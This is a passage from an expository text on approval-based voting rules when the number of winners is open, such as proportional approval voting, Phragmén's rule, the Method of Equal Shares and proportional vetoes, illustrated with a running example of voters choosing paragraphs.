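If voter 10 marks only P8, the only smallest representing set is P1 and P8, so P8 is certain to be chosen. This would hold even if a thousand more people approved P1 and nobody else approved P8. Brams and Kilgour give a similar case with twelve voters, where item a has eleven approvals, d has seven and e has four. The smallest representing set is a and e, because the one voter who did not approve a marked only e.

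A voter who approves only one item forces that item into the set, so the rule rewards short ballots. If ten people each write a paragraph and approve only their own, the text will have all ten paragraphs. Requiring a minimum number of approvals per item would prevent this but would leave some voters unrepresented.

The group could also require the set to represent only a certain share of the voters. At 90 per cent, P1 is enough in the running example. By the argument above, the greedy method reaches 90 per cent with at most about 2.3 times as many items as the smallest set that represents everyone, however many voters there are. The drawback is that counting represented voters doesn't show whether the excluded tenth are scattered people with unrelated wishes or a minority that agrees on everything.

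### Counting only groups that agree

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduces a condition called *justified representation*. When n voters choose k items, the condition requires that every group of at least n/k voters who all approve a common item include at least one voter who approves a chosen item. Fewer than k items may be enough to meet it. *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) studies the smallest sets that do.

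When the number of winners is not fixed, k only determines how large a group must be to count. If a single voter counts as a group, the smallest set is the minimal representing committee. If a group needs two or more members, P1 alone is enough in the running example, because it misses only voter 10. This condition is weak. Voters 8, 9 and 10 all approve P5 and P6, but the group counts as represented because voters 8 and 9 approve P1.

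A greedy method meets the condition with at most k items. It keeps adding the item with the most unrepresented supporters and stops when every remaining item has fewer than n/k unrepresented supporters. Each added item represents at least n/k new voters, so the method adds at most k items. Some elections need all k, for example when the voters form k equal blocks that each approve a different item.

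The Chamberlin–Courant rule also meets the condition, as *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) shows. Suppose n/k unrepresented voters shared an approved item. Then for at least one of the k chosen items, fewer than n/k voters would approve it and no other chosen item. Replacing that item with the shared one would represent more voters, so the rule would not have chosen the original set.

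Elkind and colleagues show that far fewer than k items are usually enough when ballots are random. Suppose each voter approves each item independently with probability p. The chance that a voter approves a particular item outside the set but none of the s items in it is p(1 − p)^s. If this is below 1/k and there are many voters, there is almost certainly no group of n/k voters who all approve the same item but approve nothing in the set. For k = 10, four items are enough whatever the value of p, and in general k/2 items are enough. Any four items would do in the k = 10 case, even four chosen at random, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

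The simulations also included more structured elections, in which voters and items had random positions on a line or in a square and voters approved the items near them. Of the 32,000 simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 items and k = 10, including the purely random ones, only one needed more than five items to give every voter something. On average, the greedy method used less than one item more than the minimum.

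In the worst case, the greedy method chooses up to √(2n) times as many items as the smallest set, but the example that shows this also gives a good reason not to insist on the smallest set. With 100 voters and k = 10, nine items have ten supporters each, with no overlap. A tenth item has nine supporters, one from each of those groups. The last ten voters each approve a different item that nobody else approves. The tenth item alone meets the condition, since it leaves only nine unrepresented voters in each group. The greedy method chooses the first nine items, which represent 90 voters instead of nine.

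Chingoma and colleagues discuss a stricter condition, *strong justified representation*. For each item with at least n/k supporters, the set must contain some item that all of those supporters approve. A set of fixed size cannot always meet this condition. In one of their examples, 12 voters choose three items, but the condition requires four.

When the size is open, this requirement can always be met, because the group can accept every item that reaches the required share. The smallest set then leaves out any item whose supporters all approve some other, more popular item. In the running example, everyone who approves P2, P3, P4 or P7 also approves P1, and everyone who approves P6 or P8 also approves P5. For any required share from 10 to 40 per cent, the smallest set is therefore P1 and P5, with no tie to break and little computation. But a single extra approval can change the result. If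 voter 10 also approved P4, the set would have to include P4, because its supporters would no longer all approve P1. In a large election such exceptions are likely, and the method would probably return most of the items that reach the required share.

### How few items are enough on ranked ballots

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine began a related line of research on ranked ballots. They call a set a *Condorcet winning set* if, for every outside item, fewer than half of the voters prefer that item to everything in the set, and they ask how small such a set can be. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that sometimes no single item has this property.

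Charikar, Lassota and colleagues proved that six items are always enough, however many voters and items there are, in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024). Song, Nguyen and Lin reduced this to five in *A few good choices* (2025). Some elections need three, and the conjecture that three are always enough is listed as open in *Winning in the Limit* (2026). According to *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026), four are enough if voters and items are points in a plane and voters prefer nearer items.

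Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short proof that five items can be chosen so that no majority of voters prefers any single outside item to all five. For any level t between 0 and 1, there is a lottery over the items such that at most a share 1 − t of the voters rank any given item "high", meaning that they prefer it to a random draw with probability above t. An item is "good" for a voter if the voter ranks high every item they prefer to it. If k items are drawn from the lottery, the chance that none is good for a given voter is at most t^k, so some set of k items lacks a good item for at most a share t^k of the voters. Anyone who prefers an outside item to the whole set either has no good item in the set or ranks the outside item high, so these voters make up at most a share 1 − t + t^k. For k = 5 and t = 0.67, this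 is about 46.5 per cent.

Approval ballots allow much stronger guarantees. A voter prefers an outside item to the whole set only if they approve that item and nothing in the set. If an outside item still has u such supporters after k greedy steps, each step must have represented at least u new voters. So (k + 1)u is at most n, and u is at most n/(k + 1).

| Items in the set | Ranked ballots: proven maximum who prefer an outside item | Ranked ballots: no guarantee can be lower than | Approval ballots: maximum |
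|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 62% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 53% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33% | 17% |

These guarantees assume that each voter cares only about the best item in the set, which is reasonable for a menu or a focus group.

### Opposition and the size of groups

A binding text also binds voters to the items they did not approve. Take the earlier example in which 66 of 100 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. One smallest representing set, a, d and e, gives every voter one approved item and two unwanted ones. If an unwanted item harms a voter as much as an approved one helps, all 100 voters would be better off with no text. The rule can still select this set because it requires only that each voter get at least one approved item and that the set be as small as possible.

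In the same example, the size of a group makes no difference, since the 66 voters get one item and so does the single voter who approves e. If 98 voters approved a, b and c and only one approved d, the result would be the same. Chingoma and colleagues defend this when the aim is diversity, for example in a summary of a public discussion, which should show the range of opinions and let more participants see that their input counted. They object to counting isolated individuals, since people belong to communities, and would instead protect groups that agree on something, but without giving larger groups more items. In a text that settles what the group will do, the 66 voters could reasonably object that they have no more say than one person.

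## Giving each group its share of the outcome

Proportional rules give larger groups more influence, unlike the rules for smallest representing sets. Researchers developed nearly all of them for a fixed number of winners, k, and both the rules and their guarantees change when k is not fixed.

### What a group can claim when k is fixed

When n voters choose k items, justified representation requires that in any group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same item, at least one gets an item they approve. Plain approval voting can fail even this requirement. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, three voters choose three items. One approves only a, and the other two approve b, c and d. Approval voting selects b, c and d, so the first voter gets nothing, although one voter is a large enough group, since n/k is 1.

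The condition does little for large groups. Suppose three items are chosen, 98 of 100 voters approve a and b, one approves c and one approves d. The set of a, c and d then satisfies the condition. Aziz and colleagues therefore define *extended justified representation* (EJR), which requires that whenever at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ items, at least one of those voters approves at least ℓ of the chosen items. In this example the 98 voters are a large enough group for ℓ = 2, so a and b must both be chosen.

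*Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) proposes a weaker version, PJR, in which the members of the group need only approve ℓ chosen items between them. Suppose n voters are filling n places. They all approve the same n items, and each also approves one item that nobody else does. Choosing only the n individual items satisfies PJR, even though each voter then gets one approved item instead of n.

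In the running example with k = 3, four voters can claim one paragraph and seven can claim two. Plain approval selects P1, P2 and P3, and this text satisfies EJR even though voter 10 gets nothing. Voters 1 to 7 agree on P1 and P2 and get both. Voters 7 to 10 agree on P5 and don't get it, but three of them get P1. EJR also accepts P1, P2 and P5, so we need a rule to choose between the two texts.

### Three proportional rules

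Proportional approval voting (PAV), which gives credits of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, selects P5 over P3 by 14.83 points to 14.5, so the resulting text is P1, P2 and P5.

PAV always satisfies justified representation. To see why, suppose n/k of the n voters approve a common item but none of the k chosen items. If another voter approves j of the chosen items, removing any one of them lowers that voter's score by 1/j, so the losses from removing each item separately add up to one point. At most n − n/k voters approve any chosen item, so removing the least valuable one lowers the total score by less than n/k points. Replacing it with the common item adds at least n/k points, so the swap would raise the total score and PAV would not have selected the original set. Aziz and colleagues extend the result to EJR. They also prove that no other scale of credits gives a rule of this kind that always satisfies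 EJR.

The other two rules divide the cost of items instead of the benefit. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019) traces both approaches to the 1890s, when Swedish conservatives expected universal suffrage to put them in the minority and wanted an electoral system to protect them. The mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a method in 1894, and Thorvald Thiele answered with the rule now called PAV. According to the paper, PAV distributes welfare fairly, whereas Phragmén's approach distributes power fairly.

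In Phragmén's sequential rule, each chosen item is a load of one unit, which its supporters carry together. At every step the rule adds the item that keeps the heaviest load on any voter as low as possible. It adds P1 first, and voters 1 to 9 carry 1/9 each. Adding P2 raises the load on voters 1 to 7 to 0.25. Adding P3 next would raise its six supporters to 0.42, while adding P5 would raise its four supporters only to 0.37, because voter 10 carries nothing yet. The text is again P1, P2 and P5.

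The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter the same amount of money. If ten voters want to choose three items and each item costs a dollar, each voter gets 30 cents. Supporters split the price of an item equally, and anyone who can't afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. The rule always buys the item whose highest individual payment is lowest.

- P1 costs its nine supporters 11 cents each.
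- P2 costs its seven supporters 14 cents each, which leaves voters 1 to 7 with less than 5 cents each.
- The six supporters of P3 now have 28 cents between them, and the four supporters of P5 have 72.

Nobody can afford a third paragraph, so the method stops after buying P1 and P2. The organizers then need a way to fill the last place. If everyone had 37 cents instead of 30, the method would buy P5.

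### Why none of them settles the number

PAV is a Thiele method, so adding an item never lowers its score, and nothing in the rule limits the number of winners. Phragmén's rule also continues until someone stops it or no supported item is left. The Method of Equal Shares stops by itself, but only because k sets the budget. With k = 8, each voter has 80 cents and the method buys P1 to P6.

LiquidFeedback, an online platform for collective decisions, uses a relative of PAV that avoids the question by only sorting proposals. It starts with the whole pool and repeatedly removes the item whose loss reduces PAV credit the least. On the running example this gives the order P1, P2, P5, P3, P4, P6, P7, P8. This order puts P5 above two more popular paragraphs but doesn't show where to cut the list. Papasotiropoulos (2026), in *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule*, constructs, for every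 ℓ, elections in which the rule gives nothing to a group that deserves ℓ items. If the rule removes no more than two items, however, the result always satisfies EJR.

Even a small change in k can matter for proportionality. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, took 369 votes on city budgets, ignored the costs of the projects, and estimated what share of all possible sets of k projects would satisfy the proportionality conditions. In some votes the share jumped when k changed by one, and it could rise and fall several times as k grew.

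Researchers have used justified representation and a stricter condition called EJR+. With n voters and k chosen items, EJR+ applies to any ℓ × n/k voters who all approve an item that was left out, even if they agree on nothing else. At least one of them must approve at least ℓ of the chosen items. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* notes that real ballots usually overlap too little for many groups to have a claim under extended justified representation (EJR), which makes the stricter EJR+ useful.

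In 56 of 360 votes, at most 5 per cent of the possible sets satisfied EJR+ when k was half the number of projects. In many of the other votes, nearly every set did. Boehmer and colleagues chose this k because it maximised the number of votes in which EJR+ ruled out a noticeable share of sets, so EJR+ would probably be less restrictive in a typical vote at another k.

A strict condition such as justified representation still leaves a wide choice. In 329 of the 369 votes, two sets with no project in common both satisfied it. The Method of Equal Shares often chose more than 90 per cent of the projects that plain approval voting would have chosen, so a group that adopts it should expect only a few changes to the list.

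The size a group needs to have a claim is also somewhat arbitrary. *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker and Frank, 2025) describes a company with four sites of five people each, which wants three representatives. Everyone approves the candidate from their own site. The manager, the salesperson and the engineer at each site also approve a candidate for their role. PAV elects three of the site candidates and leaves the fourth site with nobody. That violates no condition, because five people are fewer than 20/3. Electing the three role candidates would leave out only two people at each site. Becker and Frank suggest lowering the required group size as far as the ballots allow in each election, though the calculation still starts from a given k.

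### Counting the items left out

Freeman, Kahng and Pennock (2020), in *Proportionality in Approval-Based Elections With a Variable Number of Winners*, do not fix the number of winners, k. Counting only the approved items that are selected would again favour selecting everything, so they assume that a voter gains one unit from each approved item that is selected and each unapproved item that is left out. Their main example is a ballot with several yes-or-no measures, where someone who votes no on a measure is as pleased to see it fail as someone else is to see another pass.

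A voter's satisfaction is then the number of candidate items minus the Hamming distance between her ballot and the outcome, so majority rule maximizes total satisfaction.

There are now m decisions to share out, one for each item in the pool, so m replaces k. A group is *ℓ-large* if it has at least ℓ × n/m voters. It is *ℓ-cohesive* if its members agree on at least ℓ items, where agreeing means that all of them approve the item or none of them does. A group that is both should have an average satisfaction of at least ℓ. Freeman and colleagues call this condition *average satisfaction*. A rule achieves a fraction α of it if the rule guarantees every such group an average satisfaction of at least α × ℓ.

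In the running example, eight paragraphs and ten voters mean one decision for every 1.25 voters.

| Group | Items they agree on | Average they deserve | Average under P1, P2, P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 to 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Voters 7 to 10 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Voters 8 to 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Voters 9 and 10 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The majority text meets these claims and those of every other group, which is surprising because it seemed to treat voters 8 to 10 badly. Seven of the nine units of satisfaction those three voters receive come from paragraphs that were left out.

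### Why the weaker conditions lose their force

EJR, PJR and justified representation all carry over to this setting if "approves a chosen item" becomes "agrees with the decision on an item". But PJR and justified representation then demand very little, because when members of a group disagree about an item, at least one of them will agree with the decision. Voters 8, 9 and 10 disagree about paragraphs P1, P7 and P8, so each of those three decisions will match the view of at least one of them. PJR entitles the group to only two such decisions, so every outcome satisfies it for this group.

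Justified representation is weaker still, because a group that needs to win only one decision has no complaint if its members disagree on even one.

This is why Freeman and colleagues prefer an average, which counts the members who lost as well as those who won. They also regard EJR as a sensible requirement. It demands that one member of the group agree with ℓ decisions, which disagreement within the group doesn't guarantee. The Method of Equal Shares satisfies EJR when k is fixed, but the adapted version can violate it. Freeman and colleagues could not determine whether adapted PAV and Phragmén's rule satisfy it.

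### How much a rule can guarantee

No deterministic rule can always give every group its full average. Suppose two voters decide on m items, where m is odd, and one approves every item while the other approves none. Each voter is half of the electorate and so deserves to win m/2 decisions, but one of them will win at most (m − 1)/2. The rule therefore gives that voter at most a fraction (m − 1)/m of the deserved amount.

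This proof lets ℓ be a fraction, since m/2 is not a whole number when m is odd. If ℓ must be a whole number, as in the definition, each voter deserves only (m − 1)/2, and an even split gives them that. The proof for even m avoids this problem. It uses four voters, who approve all the items, all but the last, only the last, and none. The first two are half of the electorate, and so are the last two. Each pair agrees on m − 1 items, so each pair deserves an average of m/2. If the set contains more than half of the items, the last two voters average at most (m − 1)/2, and if it contains fewer, the first two do. If it contains exactly half, the first two average (m − 1)/2 when the last item is included, and the last two do when it is not. With eight paragraphs, then, no rule can guarantee groups more than 7/8 of what they deserve.

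That ceiling rises towards 1 as the pool grows. Freeman and colleagues adapt the three familiar rules so that voters earn credit, carry loads or spend money for keeping items out as well as for getting them in. None of the adapted rules can guarantee more than 1/2, however large the pool.

With eight items, the example has 16 voters. Seven approve everything, seven approve everything except the last item, one approves only the last item, and one approves nothing. The last two voters are an eighth of the electorate and agree that the first seven items should stay out, so they deserve to agree with one decision on average. All three rules include the first seven items, although Phragmén's does so here only if a tie is broken that way. Whether or not the eighth item is included, exactly one of the two voters agrees with that decision, so their average is one-half.

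### Leaving it to chance

A simple lottery that includes each item independently, with probability equal to the share of voters who approve it, has a better guarantee. A group of at most a third of the voters gets everything it deserves, on average over the possible draws. This is because each item adds at least the group's share of the electorate to the group's average satisfaction, which over m items comes to at least ℓ. For larger groups the guarantee is 29/32 of what they deserve, or about 91 per cent.

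The worst case is a group containing two-thirds of the voters. Suppose five of twelve voters approve all three items, three approve only the first two, and four approve nothing. The first eight voters agree on two items and make up two-thirds of the electorate, so they deserve an average of 2 decisions that match their ballots. The first two items are each included with probability 8/12 and the third with probability 5/12, which gives the eight voters an expected average of 29/16 matching decisions.

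Nobody can gain from an insincere ballot under this rule, because a mark affects only that item's chance of being chosen. But the result does not prove that randomness is necessary. With eleven or more items, the ceiling for rules without randomness is higher than 29/32, so a better one might exist, though nobody had found it when Freeman and colleagues wrote.

In the running example, the lottery includes 3.7 paragraphs on average (standard deviation 1.2), the same as the average ballot. It includes P8 one time in ten and omits P1 one time in ten. Compared with majority rule, voter 10's expected satisfaction rises from 2 to 2.9, and that of voters 1 to 5 falls from 7 to 5.7. However, the lottery guarantees proportional shares only in expectation, before the draw. If a group votes on only one text, there is a single draw, with about an 11 per cent chance of producing the majority text, with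 or without P4. A group that votes on many texts over the years may find a lottery easier to accept.

### What later work has settled

Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, study the same model as a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as those parties make when negotiating a coalition programme. In their view, the result that PAV guarantees a group no more than half of what it deserves is "misleading". In the example with 16 voters, the group loses half of one decision, which is a large fraction only because its claim is so small. Skowron and Górecki prove that PAV gives a group that deserves ℓ decisions an average of more than 3ℓ/4 − 1, so a group that deserves 40 gets an average of more than 29. In elections with a fixed k, PAV guarantees a group that deserves ℓ a higher average, ℓ − 1, according to *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules* (2018). *Optimal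 Average Satisfaction and Extended Justified Representation in Polynomial Time* (2017) shows that no rule can improve on ℓ − 1 by any constant amount. Skowron and Górecki don't know whether 3/4 is the best possible figure for PAV in their model.

PAV also gives a guarantee to groups whose members need not agree on anything. If a group makes up a share α of the voters and there are m decisions, its members get their way on more than αm/2 − 1 decisions on average. The factor of one-half is unavoidable, because if two halves of the electorate disagree on everything, the average across all voters is only m/2. With 100 paragraphs to decide on, any 40 per cent of the voters will get their way on more than 19 on average. With eight paragraphs, they are guaranteed an average of only 0.6.

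In this setting, the Method of Equal Shares leaves at most one item undecided. Suppose there are m items, each decision costs a dollar, and the voters start with m dollars between them. If two items were undecided at the end, at least two dollars would remain. For either item, the voters who want it in and those who want it out together hold all of that money, so one side has at least a dollar and could have bought the decision.

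The running example comes very close to a different outcome. Each voter has 80 cents. The method puts P1, P2 and P3 in and P4, P6, P7 and P8 out, and then has one dollar left and one decision to make, on P5. Voters 7 to 10 want it in and hold 99.8 cents. They can't quite pay, so the decision falls to a majority vote, which keeps P5 out. (Breaking a tie along the way differently leads to the same text.)

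Under adapted PAV, the text with only P1 and P2 ties with the four-paragraph text P1, P2, P3 and P5, because each voter is equally satisfied with both.

Voters may also have no opinion on some paragraphs, perhaps because they haven't read them. Skowron and Górecki show that PAV handles such abstentions but the plain Method of Equal Shares doesn't. If all voters care about the same half of the issues and split into two opposed groups, the larger group can use the money meant for the other half to buy every decision that matters. They fix this with an auction in which either side can overturn a decision by offering more than its current price, and the side that loses the decision gets its money back. Prices rise until neither side can afford everything.

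The auction and PAV can still reflect different ideas of fairness. Suppose two groups of equal size face 40 issues. The first wants "no" on all of them, while the second cares only about the first 20 and wants "yes" on those. PAV gives the second group the first 20 issues and the first group the remaining 20, so both are equally satisfied. The auction gives the first group the 20 issues that matter only to it and splits the first 20 evenly.

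*A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) covers both fixed and open sizes in one framework. Each election specifies which sets of items are allowed. A group deserves ℓ items if, for every allowed set the other voters might propose, either ℓ items that the whole group approves can be added without breaking the restrictions, or the proposed set is so large that ℓ items would be less than the group's share of the combined total. Whatever the restrictions, some allowed set always satisfies the basic version of this condition. The model represents an open size by pairing each item with a second candidate that stands for leaving it out, and every allowed set contains exactly one of the two. These second candidates can also represent explicit votes against an item.

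If 30 per cent of the voters agree on p paragraphs, the condition gives them at least 0.3p (rounded down) decisions in their favour. PAV always satisfies the condition when each paragraph is a separate decision, but it can fail when the restrictions are more complicated, for example if admitting one paragraph can require removing two others. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) likewise finds that when decisions depend on each other, representation guarantees of this kind can always be met only for restricted agendas.

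This doesn't answer the question that Freeman and colleagues left open, because their version of EJR requires more for groups that agree on only some of the decisions. Voters 7 to 10 are 40 per cent of the voters and agree on three paragraphs. Freeman and colleagues allot them 40 per cent of all eight decisions, which rounds down to three, and the group agrees on enough paragraphs to receive all three. Masařík and colleagues allot them 40 per cent of the three paragraphs they agree on, which rounds down to one. Freeman and colleagues' version lets a group use its whole influence on the few decisions its members agree on. Masařík and colleagues' version is easier to satisfy, but it gives a group little unless its members agree on a lot.

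### Is leaving an item out worth as much as getting one in?

When the number of winners isn't fixed, all these guarantees give a voter equal credit for keeping out a paragraph they don't want and including one they do. That is reasonable for ballot measures, where someone can reword a question so that yes becomes no, but a paragraph can't be reversed this way.

The tie under PAV shows the effect of the assumption. In the running example, every voter approves exactly one of P3 and P5, so adding both to P1 and P2 gives each voter one wanted paragraph and one unwanted one. If these cancel out, nobody cares whether the text has two paragraphs or four. Suppose that getting a wanted paragraph in is worth 1 and keeping an unwanted one out is worth w, the weight of a blank in a net approval score. Then all ten voters prefer the longer text if w is below 1 and the shorter one if w is above 1.

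In a larger example, 60 voters approve paragraphs A1 to A10 and 40 approve B1 to B10. PAV and the Method of Equal Shares both give the 60 voters twelve of the twenty decisions and the 40 voters eight, but they don't determine which decisions each group gets. If the 60 get all ten A paragraphs included and two B paragraphs left out, the 40 get the other eight B paragraphs included, and the text has 18 paragraphs. If the 60 instead get all ten B paragraphs left out and two A paragraphs included, the 40 get the other eight A paragraphs left out, and the text has two paragraphs, neither of which the 40 approve. The two texts are equally proportional when w = 1. With a lower w, all 100 voters prefer the longer text, and with a higher w they all prefer the shorter one. So a proportional rule of this type can share out the decisions fairly and still leave the length of the text almost completely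 open.

The assumption also means that adding items nobody approves can satisfy a minority's claim. Suppose someone adds twenty such paragraphs to the pool. Majority rule still selects A1 to A10. Before the addition, the 40 voters deserved to win eight decisions and won none. Now they deserve 16 of 40 and win 20, because they too wanted the added paragraphs kept out. Their claim is met, although the text is the same and contains nothing they approve. The condition of Masařík and colleagues has the same weakness, since the 40 voters agree with one another on all 40 items and deserve 16 there as well.

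Adding twenty worthless paragraphs reduces the smaller group's share under PAV. Each voter already has 20 satisfactory decisions from keeping those paragraphs out, so PAV assigns more similar values to further ones and gives the 40 voters only four of the twenty contested decisions instead of eight. The Method of Equal Shares still gives them eight. Each voter now has 40 cents instead of 20, but all 100 voters pay 20 cents each to keep the worthless paragraphs out, so both sides have as much left for the contested paragraphs as before. This is a good reason to prefer the Method of Equal Shares to PAV when anyone can add a paragraph.

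Freeman and colleagues name the equal values as a limitation and expect that extending their work to unequal values will be difficult. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) develops proportional rules for voters who give numerical values to the options, under general restrictions on the outcome. In principle, this allows a vote in which leaving out an unwanted paragraph is worth more or less than including a wanted one. Someone still has to choose that relative value, which should be close to zero for a menu and at least 1 for a binding text. Voters also cannot show on an approval ballot that they find one unwanted paragraph a mild nuisance and another intolerable.

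## Protecting groups from items they reject

The proportional rules for an open number of winners count excluding an item the same as including one. A group can therefore win its full share of the decisions and still have the one item it cannot accept imposed on it. Aziz and colleagues give the example of a board choosing funding cuts. A member gains little when her favourite cuts are included, since they are only the least painful ones. It matters more to her that her group does not bear too many of the cuts it dreads.

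### Moulin's proportional veto

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group's power to exclude options should be proportional to its size, so that 30 per cent of the voters can rule out about 30 per cent of the options. His principle applies to elections with ranked ballots and a single winner. Suppose ten people have to adopt one of three drafts. Six rank them A, B, C and four rank them C, B, A. A majority vote selects A, which four people like least. Under Moulin's principle, a group needs more than 10/3 members to exclude one draft and more than 20/3 to exclude two. The four can exclude A and the six can exclude C, but neither group is large enough to exclude a second draft, so B wins.

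A group of voters blocks an option x if all its members prefer every option in some set Y to x, and the group is large enough to exclude everything outside Y. The options that no group blocks make up the *proportional veto core*, which Moulin proved always contains at least one option. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), the core never contains an option that more than n/m voters rank last, where n is the number of voters and m the number of options.

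*A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) describes a simple way to find an option in the core. All voters add points at the same speed to the option they like least. When an option reaches one point, it drops out, and the voters who were adding to it move to their next-worst option. The last option left wins. With the three drafts, C drops out first, when A has two-thirds of a point. The six voters who were adding to C then add to B, but A reaches one point when B has only half a point, so B wins.

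Researchers have since applied the core to whole texts, including texts nobody has written yet. A group that votes on separate paragraphs needs a veto over sets of items.

### Vetoes on approval ballots

An approval ballot does not rank the items, and turning it into a ranking by breaking ties arbitrarily can give a very bad result. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with four items, a, b, c and d, and three voters, who approve {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d} respectively. If the tie-breaking puts item a in third place on every ballot, each voter ranks a different one of b, c and d last and can exclude it. The core then contains only item a, which nobody approves.

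They start instead from a voter's *flexibility*, the share of the candidates that she approves. A voter is *s-flexible* if that share is at least s. A rule's guarantee at the threshold s is the smallest share r such that every group of more than rn s-flexible voters includes at least one who approves the winner. Such a group can therefore block any candidate that all its members reject. The members don't have to agree on what they approve, whereas Moulin's principle requires them all to prefer the same alternatives. A lower r is better because it gives smaller groups a veto.

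No rule can guarantee less than r = 1 − s. If every voter approves half of a long list and the approvals are spread evenly, about half of the voters reject whichever candidate wins. Approval voting guarantees only 1/(1 + s). Suppose slightly more than a third of the voters approve only candidate a, and the others each approve half of the remaining candidates, spread evenly. Every other candidate then has approval from about a third of the voters, so a wins although nearly two-thirds reject it.

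| Each member of the group approves at least | Best possible r | Approval voting | Approvals weighted by flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the candidates | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 57% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 24% |

Weighting each approval by the voter's flexibility f helps, but is optimal at only one threshold. Halpern and colleagues find that the weight 1/(1 − f) is optimal at every threshold, and that no other scoring rule has this property. The reason is easier to see in an equivalent rule that gives each voter m veto points, one per candidate, to divide equally among the candidates she rejects. The candidate with the fewest points wins. The n voters hand out at most nm points in total, so the winner receives at most n. Each s-flexible voter who rejects the winner gives it at least 1/(1 − s) points, so there are at most (1 − s)n such voters.

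The rule rewards long ballots, whereas the experiments with image questions described earlier penalized them, because a long ballot there was a sign of doubt. Halpern and colleagues think the right choice depends on the setting. If a community is choosing a project to fund, people who approve many projects may find the few they reject unacceptable. But if one party runs twenty candidates and another runs two, the first party's voters are not more flexible just because they mark more names. In an open pool, a faction could lengthen its members' ballots by writing more paragraphs. A voter can also exaggerate her opposition to one item by approving all the others. In a pool of eight, someone who approves everything except P1 puts all eight of her points on P1, while someone who approves half the pool puts two points on each item she rejects.

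For k winners, Halpern and colleagues count a voter as satisfied if she approves at least t of them. The best possible guarantee limits the share of unsatisfied voters to the chance that k items drawn at random include fewer than t that she approves. Suppose three paragraphs are chosen in the running example and t = 1. A voter who marks four paragraphs has none of them in 4 of the 56 possible sets, or 7 per cent. That is less than one voter in ten, so a rule can ensure that nobody who marks four paragraphs ends up with nothing. For voter 10, who marks three, the figure is 10 in 56, or 18 per cent, so one voter with three marks can end up with nothing, but two can't.

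A method that adds one item at a time achieves the best guarantee for all thresholds s if t is fixed in advance. No rule can be optimal both for voters who want all k winners to suit them and for voters who are content with half or fewer. The guarantee also conflicts with justified representation, which protects voters who agree on a single item even if they approve nothing else. For every k above 1, there is a threshold at which no rule can provide both.

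### Votes against an item

A ballot with approvals, disapprovals and abstentions lets a group mark the items it wants to keep out. In the earlier example from Kraiczy and colleagues, up to ten seats can be filled. Sixty voters approve the seven candidates in B and the ten in C, while the other 40 approve the ten in A, disapprove of those in B and abstain on those in C. The number of seats the 40 deserve depends on which of two models is used.

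In the *symmetric model*, keeping B out uses up part of the 40 voters' influence. As in the previous section, a voter gains one unit from each approved item that gets in and each disapproved item that stays out, but at most k items can now be chosen, and voters can abstain. A group's claim is its share of the voters multiplied by the total number of items its members all oppose or all approve, counting at most k approved items. The 40 can claim 0.4 × (7 + 10) = 6.8 units, and the 60 can claim 0.6 × 10 = 6.

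If all ten winners come from C, the 40 receive seven units, one for each candidate in B that is not elected. This meets their claim, although they approve none of the winners. PAV, extended to these ballots, returns this outcome. If one winner from C were replaced with one from A, each of the 40 would gain an eighth unit, adding 40 × 1/8 = 5 points, but each of the 60 would lose their tenth, subtracting 60 × 1/10 = 6.

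Kraiczy and colleagues prove that PAV gives a group with a claim of ℓ an average of at least (1 − 2/(k + 4))ℓ − 3/2 units. They show that PAV cannot avoid the loss of 3/2, but don't know whether it can avoid the loss from the factor 1 − 2/(k + 4). Phragmén's rule, adapted so that voters save up to pay for vetoes as well as items, guarantees an average of (ℓ − 1)/2 under a stricter definition of the claim.

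Under both rules, a group can lose a seat by vetoing an item that would not have been elected anyway. Suppose there is one seat, three voters approve b and oppose a, two other voters approve c, and nobody approves a. Under Phragmén's rule, the three have saved enough for one purchase at time 1/3. If they spend it on keeping a out, they have to start saving again, and the other two fill the seat by buying c at time 1/2. If the three had not voted against a, they would have bought b at time 1/3. PAV also elects c.

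One remedy is to ignore votes against items that would lose anyway. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that this preserves a rule's guarantee of average satisfaction. In the larger example, it could restore the 40 voters' four seats. If nobody voted against B, PAV would give four seats to A and six to B and C together. If it broke ties in favour of C, nobody from B would win, so the votes against B would be ignored. Ideally, the target of every remaining veto would also win without that veto. Sometimes no selection of vetoes meets both conditions, under either PAV or Phragmén's rule. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore propose weaker versions, such as checking each veto just before the group pays for it.

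In the *asymmetric model*, voters gain only from approved items that get in, and blocking an item costs them nothing. Two guarantees replace the single claim:

- **Representation.** Take a group whose members all approve the same ℓ items. If the group still has at least ℓ × n/k members after subtracting the opponents of any one of those items, some member must get at least ℓ approved items. Nobody opposes A or C, so the 60 can claim six seats and the 40 can claim four.
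- **Group veto.** Take a group whose members all oppose the same set of items. If the voters who approve something in that set outnumber the group by at most ℓ × n/k, at most ℓ items from the set may get in. The supporters of B outnumber its opponents by 20, so at most two candidates from B may win.

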